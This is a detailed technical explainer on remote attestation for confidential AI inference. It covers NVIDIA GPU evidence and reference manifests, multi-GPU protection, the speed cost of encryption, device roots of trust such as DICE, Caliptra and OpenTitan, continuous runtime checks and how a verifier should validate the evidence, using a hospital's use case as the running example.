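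The verifier queries NVIDIA's revocation service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether the certificates are still valid. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can report, the verifier also checks each response's signature and nonce. The nonce prevents the host from replaying a "good" response from before a certificate was revoked. Unlike Intel's cached lists, this method requires a connection to the revocation service for each fresh response.

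If NVIDIA has only put a certificate on hold, the results carry a warning. The relying party should decide in advance whether to accept a GPU with that warning.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with its size and type. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier uses to download a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is a signed file of the measurements that NVIDIA expects.

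The verifier checks each RIM's signature and certificates, again using its own copy of the root. It merges the two lists, confirms that they don't both set a value for the same record, and compares the expected values with the report. A single mismatch fails the GPU. The results also show whether the nonce matches, whether secure boot is on, and whether the GPU's debugging features are off.

NVIDIA publishes the RIMs, and a page on the IETF's wiki shows how to list them and download one for a particular driver or VBIOS version. A researcher could keep copies and notice if NVIDIA changed the expected hash for a version it had already released. The RIMs give outsiders more to check than the bare version numbers in an AMD report. But nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild the closed firmware from source, so a match with a RIM shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, not that it is safe.

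A match doesn't show that the firmware is recent either. The verifier downloads the RIM for the version given in the report, so an old driver with a known flaw can match its own old RIM. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that RIM's certificate, the verifier needs a rule that sets the oldest acceptable version.

If every check passes, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state. The inference program cannot use the GPU until then. The reviewer of build H has to confirm that the code waits for the checks to pass.

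The program that checks the evidence can run in the CVM or in a cloud service that NVIDIA operates. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, both versions compare the evidence with measurements from NVIDIA's RIM service. So a customer who runs the local version still depends on NVIDIA for the GPU's identity, the reference values and notice of revoked keys.

### What researchers could confirm on an H100

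The study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University is a revised version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a CVM because their system didn't yet support more.

NVIDIA publishes the source code for its kernel driver and its attestation tools, so the team could modify both to record what passed through them. CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU, is closed source, so they replaced the encryption library it calls with a version that logged each call. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

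The researchers extracted the certificate chain and the attestation report, and identified all 44 session keys. They also tested the firewall that should stop the host from reading the GPU's control registers. A program read the whole 16-megabyte range in four-byte steps, first with protection off and then with it on, making about 4.2 million reads each time. With protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With protection on, the figure fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. This is good evidence that the firewall works for reads, but only NVIDIA knows what most of the remaining fields do.

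The team also traced six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU and found that the host could still see some control information and timing even where the GPU and driver encrypted the contents. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues couldn't examine the firmware in the GPU's security processors, so they couldn't settle some basic design questions, such as which processor handles attestation. Speakers in an NVIDIA talk said it was the FSP, while the company's patents describe it as running on SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for someone who already trusts NVIDIA's firmware, but an auditor who wants to examine the code that produces the report would first need to know where it runs.

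CUDA is a bigger gap for the hospital because it transfers weights, prompts and programs to the GPU. The team saw CUDA request session keys and call encryption functions, but they could only infer how it protects each kind of data. They therefore rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this traffic as unknown, although they didn't find a leak.

### Connecting eight GPUs

A model with 140 gigabytes of weights doesn't fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one of the team's H100s. A server can split it across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, these links run through four NVSwitch chips. The intermediate results are computed from users' prompts, so an attacker who controlled a switch or tapped a link could read or alter sensitive data.

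NVIDIA's first solution was a setting called Protected PCIe, named after the connection between the processor and the GPUs. It assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one CVM. The CVM and the GPUs encrypt what they send each other, but the GPUs don't encrypt what they send over NVLink. NVIDIA said in its launch announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

Because the switches carry this unencrypted traffic, the verifier has to check them as well. In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA's attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, and NVIDIA's public service offers RIMs for the switches' firmware. The results for each GPU can include identifiers for its connections to the switches, which a verifier can use to check that the switch evidence comes from this server.

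Genuine switch firmware doesn't protect against someone who physically taps the links. Protected PCIe is still a large improvement over an unprotected server for the hospital, which mainly worries about administrators without physical access. But it is a poor choice for a developer who puts secret weights on a machine in someone else's building.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA has changed what it supports several times, and some recent papers are out of date. Confidential computing now works across several GPUs at once, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) states that it doesn't yet, based on an earlier report on governance hardware.

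Part of the confusion comes from the delay between announcement and release. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described eight encrypted Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for the 580 driver listed the B200 with only one GPU per CVM. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a poster promised the feature for a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver.

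NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its design for confidential containers, now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. It lists the H100 and H200 for multi-GPU use only in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the same design add the B300, also for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. The B200 benchmark discussed below ran on eight GPUs with encrypted links.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
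|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard confidential mode | One GPU per CVM | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | Eight GPUs and four switches in one CVM | Unencrypted |
| B200 or B300 | Eight GPUs in one CVM | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Inside the protected domain |

The container design also requires the operator to put every GPU on a server into confidential mode and assign them all to one CVM. This suits a large model, but it prevents the operator from dividing one server among several protected customers.

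Rubin, the newest generation, extends the protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain that contains its GPUs, its CPUs and the links between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that NVIDIA's partners would begin selling Rubin systems in the second half of the year. NVIDIA's support table for confidential containers doesn't list Rubin.

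NVIDIA makes both the Vera processors and the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, whereas on a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, the hospital relies on two chip makers. Having a single maker could make the evidence simpler to combine, but it also means that more of the evidence depends on one company's keys.

Ansari's broader doubt about training is still partly justified, because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, far more than fit in one server and often more than fit in one rack. Eight GPUs are often enough to run a finished model, however, and large companies are adopting the technology. NVIDIA says it is working with Apple and Google to run some Apple Intelligence features on protected Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud.

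### The cost in speed

Attestation itself adds little runtime overhead. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time check at startup that adds no delay to individual requests. Most of the ongoing overhead comes from the encryption that protects data after the check.

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, first with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on, then with both off. They didn't measure how long attestation or CVM startup took.

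Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The main results were:

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | About 1% fewer in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% fewer |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answer length | About 3% fewer |
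| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% fewer |
| Eight GPUs, training | Each step takes 11–13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers |

Much of the slowdown comes from the driver having to send the GPU its instructions through an encrypted channel. Each piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test with a small Qwen model, each step produced one token for each of eight requests and required about 185 submissions, so the expected delay was about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

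Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the work. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program submitted every piece separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as one bundle. The standard serving software normally copies finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next ones. Protection also made the GPU wait for each copy, but moving the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of that wait.

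Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduced the raw speed of the links by 11–18%, which matters most when GPUs exchange a lot of data for each token they produce. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges but writing the answer requires only small ones, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. This explains the difference between 14% and 3% in the table. In training, GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step, so the slowdown doesn't shrink this way.

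Protection also makes copying data from the processor to the GPU at least about 15 times slower. This lengthens startup, when the server loads the weights, but has little effect afterwards if the weights stay in the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA's own test gave broadly similar results. On a B300 system running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, NVIDIA measured 1.0–7.5% lower throughput, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is a 2% loss, near the better end of that range.

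Schambach and colleagues found a much higher throughput overhead on one H200 running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, from about 63% for the smallest batches of requests to 35% for the largest. The hardware and software differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern fits the benchmark's explanation. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time. The hospital's provider can realistically aim for an overhead of a few percent with a large model and well-tuned software, but it may lose a third of its capacity if it simply switches protection on.

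A newer connection method, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), could reduce the remaining overhead. At present, the CVM and the GPU exchange encrypted data through shared buffers because the GPU can't access the CVM's private memory. With TDISP, the CVM checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then lets it access private memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must support TDISP. NVIDIA designed Blackwell to support it, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used the shared buffers. Linux gained its first TDISP support in version 6.19, in February 2026.

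### AMD accelerators and Google TPUs

Other vendors' products can also use TDISP. AMD's version for its server processors, SEV-TIO, lets a CVM admit any suitable device after checking the device's evidence. AMD advertises verified firmware and encrypted communication between GPUs for its Instinct MI350 accelerators. To give the hospital evidence comparable to NVIDIA's, an accelerator would also need memory that the host can't read, a certified key in each chip and published reference values.

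Google uses attestation with its TPU AI chips in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025 that runs Gemini models for features on users' devices. Before a device sends any data, it uses remote attestation to check that it is connecting to a protected environment. But Google designs the chip, runs the data center and develops the model, so a user who doubts Google has no separate chip maker to rely on.

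## Covering the remaining firmware in the server

The processor and GPU reports cover the CVM and the chips that compute on the hospital's data. They usually leave out the server's other firmware, including the host BIOS and the firmware on the management controller, network cards, storage controllers and power controllers.

Intel and AMD designed their CVMs to stay secure even if most of this firmware is hostile. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the network and the disks, can stop and start CVMs, and can tamper with the buffers through which a CVM exchanges data with devices. Compromised firmware would give an attacker some of the same powers:

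| Component | Inside the CVM's TCB? | What a compromised one could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | No | Switch the server off, install other firmware on it, or block other devices' evidence |
| Host BIOS | No | Stop the CVM from starting, or help a hostile hypervisor to take over the host |
| Network card | No, unless the CVM admits it through TDISP | Drop or redirect traffic, and record when users connect and how much they send |
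| Storage controller | No | Withhold data, or return an old copy of a writable disk |
| Power controller | No | Cut the power, and perhaps disturb the processor's voltage to cause errors |

The last entry is the least certain. In glitching, an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error. Spina and colleagues classify this as a physical attack and rely on the data center's guards to prevent it. But power controllers set voltages, so an attacker might use malicious firmware in one to attempt a glitch without opening the case.

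Each "no" in the table describes the makers' design and holds only while the processor enforces that design. The Fabricked attack let a malicious host read a CVM's memory until AMD patched its processors. The Trusted Computing Group says a hostile host can still learn about a CVM, or influence it, through side effects such as timing. A customer who worries about this may have to put the host software that limits such leaks back into the TCB and ask for its measurements.

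For the hospital, this firmware mainly affects whether the service stays up. It matters more to a regulator who wants evidence about the whole machine.

### How a small device proves its state

A network card or a power controller rarely has room for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group specification, needs little more than one secret in the hardware and a way to hide it after startup. Each boot layer receives a secret derived from the secret below it and its own measurement:

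$$s_{n} = F(s_{n-1} \,\|\, m_{n})$$

Here $s_0$ is the hardware secret, $m_n$ is the measurement of layer $n$, and $F$ is a one-way function. Each layer then makes a signing key from its own secret.

The two-digit hash used earlier for measurement registers can stand in for $F$. Suppose the hardware secret is 52 and the device starts a boot loader with measurement 21, then its main firmware with measurement 64. The boot loader's secret is 80, because 5221 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 80. The main firmware's secret is 13, because 8064 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 13. If an attacker installs main firmware with measurement 65, that firmware receives 14 instead and so has a different signing key.

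The boot loader must erase the 80 before it starts the main firmware. Otherwise the attacker's firmware could combine 80 with the approved measurement, 64, and obtain the approved firmware's key.

A verifier sees a chain of certificates but never these secrets. Each layer signs a certificate that contains the next layer's public key and measurement. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a version in which the manufacturer certifies a permanent device key, and the device key certifies an "alias" key for one particular firmware image. If a flaw in that firmware leaks the alias key, the owner can install a fixed version, which gets a new key. The owner cannot recover this way from a flaw that exposes the hardware secret.

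NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card works this way and delivers its measurements over SPDM, as the GPUs do. The IETF wiki shows that outsiders can download NVIDIA's signed reference values for the card's firmware. The file for one version contains four hashes and a short number that NVIDIA's documentation for the card doesn't explain. The hospital could therefore check this card today if the operator passes on the card's signed report.

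### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Someone who can't inspect the hardware at the bottom of a DICE chain has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it, unless the design is open, as with Caliptra and OpenTitan.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip to measure that chip's firmware and sign the result. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. The CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts it, keeps the specification narrow so that competing companies can adopt it. The complete design has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Version 2.1 can also manage the keys of self-encrypting drives and attest that a drive has securely erased its data. Outsiders can read the code, the test results and an audit by NCC Group (2023).

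OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton were on sale. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked engineering samples and production chips in the laboratory. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, their work led to several hardening measures. These attacks provide better evidence than a design review alone because the researchers tested manufactured chips.

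Companies have announced more products with Caliptra than they are known to sell. At the Computex trade fair in June 2026, ASPEED, which makes management controllers, said its newest line used Caliptra (Magazine Industry USA, *ASPEED and Cupola360 showcase integrated data center management*). Axiado, which makes server-management chips, offers Caliptra as an option.

| Product | Open design | Status |
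|---|---|---|
| Chromebooks with Nuvoton's chip | OpenTitan | On sale by March 2026 |
| Google's data-center machines | OpenTitan | Google expected to deploy it later in 2026 |
| ASPEED's AST2700 management controller | Caliptra 2.x | On display in June 2026 |
| Axiado's server-management chips | Caliptra 1.0 | Optional |
| Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips, and AMD's server chips | Caliptra | The companies have committed to using it |

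A customer therefore can't assume that an AI server contains either design. Even if a server does contain one, the open part may sit beneath closed firmware, and then it produces a trustworthy hash of a program that outsiders can't read.

According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), management controller firmware ships as one large signed image, so a verifier can tell that the image changed but not which part. Engineers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense have proposed measuring each software package separately and listing it in a public transparency log. An auditor could then review only the packages that changed.

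### Google's check of a whole machine

When a server has several roots of trust, whoever checks it has to know which ones to expect and what each should report. A Google document describes how the company did this in its own data centers as of May 2024. One of those servers might have a root of trust that measures what the main processor boots and another that measures what a network card boots.

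Google writes a separate policy for each machine:

1. When technicians assemble or repair a machine, Google's control system records which roots of trust it should now contain.
2. The control system combines this record with the software it has assigned to the machine. For each root of trust, the resulting policy gives the manufacturer's root certificate, the device's unique identity, its location in the machine, its expected firmware and the expected measurement of every boot stage.
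3. Google signs the policy and stores it on the machine itself.

Google signs each policy, so a compromised machine can't alter the policy stored on it without invalidating the signature. The machine could offer an older policy that allowed vulnerable firmware, so each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke. Storing policies on the machine also lets the checking service work when a central database is down, because the service keeps its own copies of the revocation list and the public keys that authenticate policies.

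The check happens at set points in a machine's life, including just before Google's scheduler assigns it work. The scheduler sends a nonce to every root of trust, and the management controller carries the requests and the signed replies. A compromised controller can block a reply but can't forge one. If all the replies match the policy, the machine receives user data and short-lived credentials for its tasks.

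If anything differs, the machine gets no customer work. Google's repair system automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software, and the machine has to pass a new check before returning to service. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates, not attacks, so if failures rise during an update, it halts the update and alerts its engineers.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject equipment worth millions, and that a large AI supercomputer can't run unless almost all of its components work. Operators therefore have a motive to loosen their attestation policies to avoid false alarms, and customers can't see whether they have.

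Google checks these machines for its own purposes. For the hospital to repeat the check, Google would have to accept the hospital's nonce and return the signed reply from every root of trust. It would also have to publish:

- the machine's policy, with the key and revocation list needed to check it;
- the manufacturers' certificates;
- the source code, or an independent audit, behind each expected measurement;
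- a list of the components that have no root of trust, since the policy can't cover them.

The Trusted Computing Group suggests disclosing less, namely the device's vendor, its serial number and proof that it runs the intended software version. That would help a customer confirm that Google followed its own plan. The group concedes that it wouldn't expose a government order to approve a hostile build. Some of the evidence may also originate with Google, which uses its own security chip in servers and network equipment, according to Google's *Titan hardware chip*.

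Customers may gain some control over device identities. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Google and AMD engineers are promoting a specification that lets an operator or a customer install its own identity certificate on a device. A customer that accepted only devices it had enrolled itself would be better protected if someone later stole the manufacturer's signing key, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's certificate when enrolling each device.

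### Checking a server after it starts

Suppose Google's check and the hospital's own check both pass. An hour later, an attacker exploits a bug in build H and adds a program that copies prompts. If the hospital then sends a fresh nonce, the processor will still sign the same launch measurement.

Spina and colleagues propose collecting evidence for as long as the server runs. Their May 2026 draft for public comment comes from MITRE, a nonprofit US research organisation, and the security companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. It divides the evidence into three layers.

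The platform layer covers the TEE's authenticity, its firmware versions and its debug setting. The image layer covers the software the CVM loads, including containers and the files that define safety filters and system prompts. If either layer fails, trust in the machine ends immediately.

The new part is the runtime layer, for which software in the CVM collects evidence every 60 seconds by default. The software hashes the tables that the kernel uses to direct requests from programs, compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list, and monitors which programs start and which addresses they contact. The attacker's copying program would fail this check if it started a new process or connected to an unapproved address. An operator can begin in a learning mode, where unusual behaviour only raises an alert.

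If a check fails, the key service should withdraw the CVM's keys, and the operator should replace the CVM instead of trying to repair it. If the server stops reporting, trust ends after two missed intervals, or two minutes by default. An attacker could still send out many prompts between checks, and withdrawing a key doesn't recover data that has already left.

A thorough check may examine gigabytes of kernel memory. Exporting this raw evidence at 2 gigabytes a minute would send about 2.9 terabytes a day out of each server and could expose secrets. The draft therefore uses a "split verifier", in which one program gathers the evidence and a second program, inside or next to the TEE, evaluates it. Only the signed result leaves the server.

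This solves the data problem, but outsiders must trust more code on the server they are checking. An attacker who controls the kernel might deceive a judging program that runs under it. On AMD processors, the judging program can run at a more privileged level than the kernel, which makes it harder to deceive. Spina and colleagues also recommend measuring the judging program's rules, since someone who loosened them could obtain a valid signature on a false pass.

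The draft makes the application's operator responsible for the rules that define normal behaviour. That suits a company defending itself against intruders, but a regulator who suspects the company would need to review those rules as closely as the source code.

Some attacks leave no trace in this evidence. An intruder can attach hooks to kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks hash, or hide stolen data inside a permitted connection. An intruder can also change a value in a program's memory without being detected. Spina and colleagues give the example of a flag that marks a user as an administrator, and a flag that turns on the safety filter could be changed in the same way.

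The draft's section on GPUs is non-binding guidance. It recommends a signed report from every GPU, minimum driver and firmware versions, and proof that confidential mode is on. The GPU's nonce should derive from the same inputs as the processor's, so nobody can substitute a report from another session. If any GPU fails, the whole server fails. But these checks again cover only identity and settings, because GPU makers have no standard way to report what a GPU is doing as it runs. An attacker who changed the weights in GPU memory after loading could pass them all.

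Spina and colleagues report no measurements of the overhead and have not yet released their planned open-source reference version. An operator can adopt the layers one at a time, and the lightest runtime checks look worthwhile for the hospital's provider. A server with a read-only disk and one main job should start few programs and contact few addresses, so the lists of approved programs and addresses can stay short. Deep inspection of kernel memory is harder to justify there, because it adds privileged code that someone has to audit and, if Google's experience is a guide, most of its alarms will come from faulty updates.

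## Validating the evidence

A server can produce all this evidence and still be unsafe for the hospital's records, because a genuine chip will also sign the hash of a malicious program. Prem, a company that sells confidential AI inference, points out that a valid signature from the manufacturer shows only that the evidence came from real hardware. The verifier must still check that the software is the approved version and that the firmware beneath it is safe.

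### The order of the checks

A verifier for the hospital's server would work through nine checks:

| Check | Mistake it catches | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonce | Accepting a recording of old evidence | The evidence contains a different number from the one the verifier sent |
| 2. Certificate chain | Accepting a key that someone made on a laptop | The chain doesn't end at a root certificate the verifier already holds |
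| 3. Revocation | Trusting a key after its maker has withdrawn it | The certificate is on the maker's list, or the maker's service returns "revoked" |
| 4. Signature | Accepting values that the host changed on the way | The signature doesn't fit the contents |
| 5. Debug flags | Sending secrets to a CVM whose memory the host can read | A debug flag is on |
| 6. Firmware versions | Relying on protection with a published flaw | The maker's status list gives "OutOfDate", or a version number is below the verifier's minimum |
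| 7. Event log replay | Judging a log that somebody altered | The recomputed register differs from the signed one |
| 8. Reference values | Accepting real hardware that runs the wrong software | A measurement isn't on the approved list |
| 9. Policy | Accepting a sound machine that is wrong for this purpose | One of the relying party's own rules fails |

Comparing nonces first takes little computation, but a match means little until the verifier confirms the signature, since anyone can copy a nonce into an unsigned file. The verifier also has to store every nonce it sends. Birkholz and colleagues describe a lighter method for busy services, in which a distributor regularly sends the same identifier to servers and verifiers, and a verifier accepts evidence that contains one of the latest few identifiers. An attacker can replay evidence while its identifier is still accepted, so a nonce is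 the better choice for the hospital.

Revocation can fail without anyone noticing, because an old revocation list still has a valid signature. The verifier should check each list's expiry date. Intel also numbers each release of its firmware-status data, and Google Cloud includes that number in its tokens for TDX machines. The numbers only go up, so a verifier that has seen release 17 can reject release 16.

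The verifier's owner also has to decide what to do when the revocation service doesn't respond. A developer about to release model weights should withhold them. A hospital might accept a revocation status that is a few hours old, because otherwise it loses the model whenever NVIDIA's service is down. When a maker revokes a certificate, the hospital needs to know what it had already sent to the affected machine. Prem recommends recording the time, hardware identity, firmware status, policy version and decision for every check, but never prompts or keys.

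Intel's rule for the fifth check is "Never trust debuggable TEEs with secrets." To apply it, a verifier has to require the safe setting, not just reject the obvious unsafe one. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists three states for an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode: on, off, and a developer-tools mode that works like "on" but disables the security protections. A verifier that rejects only "off" would accept the developer-tools mode and let patient records into an unprotected GPU.

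Replaying the event log shows that the logged hashes are accurate, but not that their labels are. In the two-digit example, the measurements 21, 64 and 35 produce 28 whether the log labels 64 as the kernel or as something else. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* warns of a known vulnerability in the event type field and recommends established software such as go-eventlog over a home-made parser.

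### A signed token can report a failure

Many relying parties never handle the evidence themselves. They receive a token, which is an attestation result signed by a verification service, but a valid signature doesn't necessarily mean that the machine passed. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) explains that Intel Trust Authority, the company's cloud service for checking evidence, issues a token by default even if the machine fails the customer's policies. The token lists which policies matched and which did not, and the relying party has to read both lists. Customers can turn on a setting called PolicyMustMatch, which withholds the token unless every policy matches.

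Intel's guide includes a sample token for a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The processor's firmware is up to date and debugging is off. The GPU's certificate chain and signature are valid, and its nonce matches. But the GPU's measurement record 9 differs from NVIDIA's reference value, and two of the four policies are unmatched. A client that checked only Intel's signature on this token would send patient records to a GPU that had failed its measurement check.

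Attestation can fail without an attack. For example, Google Cloud lists a known issue in which GPU attestation can report a mismatch at record 9. Customers have to stop the CVM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside it doesn't help. The client should still refuse to proceed until the check passes, since it can't distinguish this fault from tampered firmware.

If attestation fails, Prem's client stops the request before any prompt leaves the user's device. It retries after brief network errors, up to four attempts in total, and distinguishes a failed attestation from a rejected account key, which the user can fix. If it sent the prompt anyway after the fourth failed attempt, an attacker who controls the network could bypass attestation by causing enough errors.

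### A valid signature on vulnerable firmware

Suppose the hospital checks its server on 1 September 2026. The nonce matches, the signature is valid, debugging is off, and every register has the expected value for build H. But the cloud company hasn't yet installed Intel's fix for the TDX module flaws announced on 11 August. If Intel also updated its status list on 11 August, the server's status is now "OutOfDate".

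Intel's *Platform TCB* describes this as common. Trust Authority applies a new status list as soon as Intel publishes it, while a cloud company needs time to update all its machines. Intel also has statuses for machines that have the latest firmware but still need a change to a hardware setting or to the software inside the CVM.

The matching measurements are only as trustworthy as the TDX module that reports them. If a flaw lets the host take over the module, the host could run other software and still report the values for build H. Intel's result lists the relevant security advisories by number, so the hospital can look up what the flaw allows.

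Rejecting the server is safest, and a developer's key service should normally do so. For the hospital, rejection means an outage that lasts until the cloud company installs the fix, which the hospital can't do itself. If every customer rejected such servers, each new status list could shut down a large part of a cloud on the day Intel published it.

A grace period avoids this, but how long a machine has to update after a fix depends on when the period starts. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months from the date of its firmware level. If that level dates from 11 February 2026, the hospital's server passes until 11 September, a month after the fix came out. If it dates from 12 November 2025, the seven months ended in June, and the server fails as soon as Intel changes its status in August. To give every machine the same 30 days after the fix, the hospital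 could wait until 10 September and then require a firmware date of 11 August 2026 or later, which another of Intel's sample policies supports.

The flaw is public throughout the grace period, and the operator decides when to patch within it. This is acceptable when the hospital's main worry is outside hackers. It is bad for a regulator, because the company under inspection could keep an exploitable flaw until the last day.

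The hospital could also accept the server with a warning and limit what it sends. Birkholz and colleagues allow for reduced access when a machine's trustworthiness is in doubt. Doctors could keep asking general medical questions while the client blocked patient records until the fix was in place. The client has to enforce that limit, because only logging the warning would have the same effect as fully accepting the server.

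Intel's policies can also accept or reject a machine based on the individual advisories that apply to it. If a policy lists tolerated advisories, a machine passes only if every advisory that applies to it is on the list, so a new flaw causes a rejection. A list of forbidden advisories lets a machine with a new flaw pass until somebody adds that advisory. The hospital would probably do best with a list of tolerated advisories, a short deadline, and a block on patient records whenever a flaw lets the host read memory.

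On an AMD server, the verifier's owner sets the minimum versions. An owner who missed AMD's bulletin would keep accepting the flawed firmware and see no warning.

### Keeping reference values current

Any update to the firmware, kernel or configuration changes a measurement, so a verifier with old reference values will reject a correctly updated server. Google Cloud tells customers not to base access policies on the TDX launch measurement or the first runtime register, because its own firmware updates can change them at any time. Customers who follow this advice avoid outages, but they no longer check the virtual firmware, on which the later registers depend.

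Verifiers can accept a signature instead of a fixed value. According to Google Cloud, a verifier can use the launch measurement to download a signed statement about that firmware, check that Google signed it, and require a minimum security version. The verifier then doesn't need a new expected value for each update, but it accepts any firmware that Google signs. In *Move fast, make shit*, Glaze doubts that many customers will ever write a stricter policy than a list of trusted signers. Such a list is still better than secure boot, because each customer can reject a version that others accept.

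Cloud companies don't supply reference values for the kernel, according to Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025), so customers have to collect them from a CVM they already consider good. Checking later machines against these values shows that they match the first one, which might itself have been compromised. If build H is reproducible, the hospital can avoid this problem because its reviewer can calculate the values without using the provider's servers.

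Now suppose the provider wants to replace build H with build J. It can't update every server at the same moment, so the verifier has to accept both for a while:

1. The provider publishes build J's source and measurements, and the reviewer reads the changes.
2. The hospital adds J to its approved list, next to H.
3. The provider updates its servers a few at a time.
4. The hospital removes H when the last server has changed, or on a fixed date.

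If the hospital is late with the second step, correct servers fail validation, and if it forgets the fourth, the old build keeps passing despite its flaws. Microsoft follows a similar timetable when it changes the signer value that identifies its verification service. It gives customers two months' notice, starts using the new value, and stops using the old one a month later.

The list of approved values grows quickly if several components change at once. If the virtual firmware, the kernel and the configuration each have two valid versions, the verifier needs six values with Intel's separate registers. If an AMD launch measurement covers all three components, it needs eight, one for each combination. With the six Intel values, the verifier also accepts combinations that nobody has tested, such as the new kernel with the old configuration, unless the policy states which versions belong together.

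Embargoes interfere with the first step. If build J fixes a flaw that is still secret, the provider can't publish the source, and the reviewer can't see what changed. The hospital must then either accept J's hash without that review or keep accepting a build with the flaw. Glaze suggests that a customer could join the industry group for PC firmware, at about $3,200 a year, and try to negotiate access to such fixes under the same embargo. A hospital without firmware specialists could accept J provisionally, based on the provider's signature, and stop accepting it if the source isn't published by an agreed date.

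The hospital may not control when the firmware changes either. Glaze notes that when a CVM restarts, it receives whatever firmware the cloud company is using at the time, so a new measurement can appear before the customer has reviewed it.

### Four services that check evidence for others

Intel, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA all offer to do this work for customers:

| Service | What it checks | What it passes on | Whom the customer has to trust |
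|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | The processor's quote and firmware status; event logs and software measurements if the customer supplies the expected values | Other register values; NVIDIA's verdict on the GPUs | Intel, and NVIDIA for the GPUs |
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | The hardware evidence, the virtual firmware of AMD CVMs, and the customer's own policy | TDX register values | Microsoft and the chip maker |
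| Google Cloud Attestation | Evidence from Google's own CVMs, against Google's reference values and policies | TDX register values; the hash and settings of the customer's container in Google's locked-down CVM image | Google, and Intel on TDX machines |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | GPU identity, driver and firmware, against NVIDIA's reference values | Driver and firmware version numbers | NVIDIA |

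Dionna Glaze, who works on confidential computing at Google, complained in *Move fast, make shit* that attestation verification services all do something different. Glaze wrote that Intel and Microsoft confirmed that a TDX quote was genuine but left customers to check the confidential VM's measurements. Google's service did compare measurements, but for its own locked-down system image, for which Google already had the expected values.

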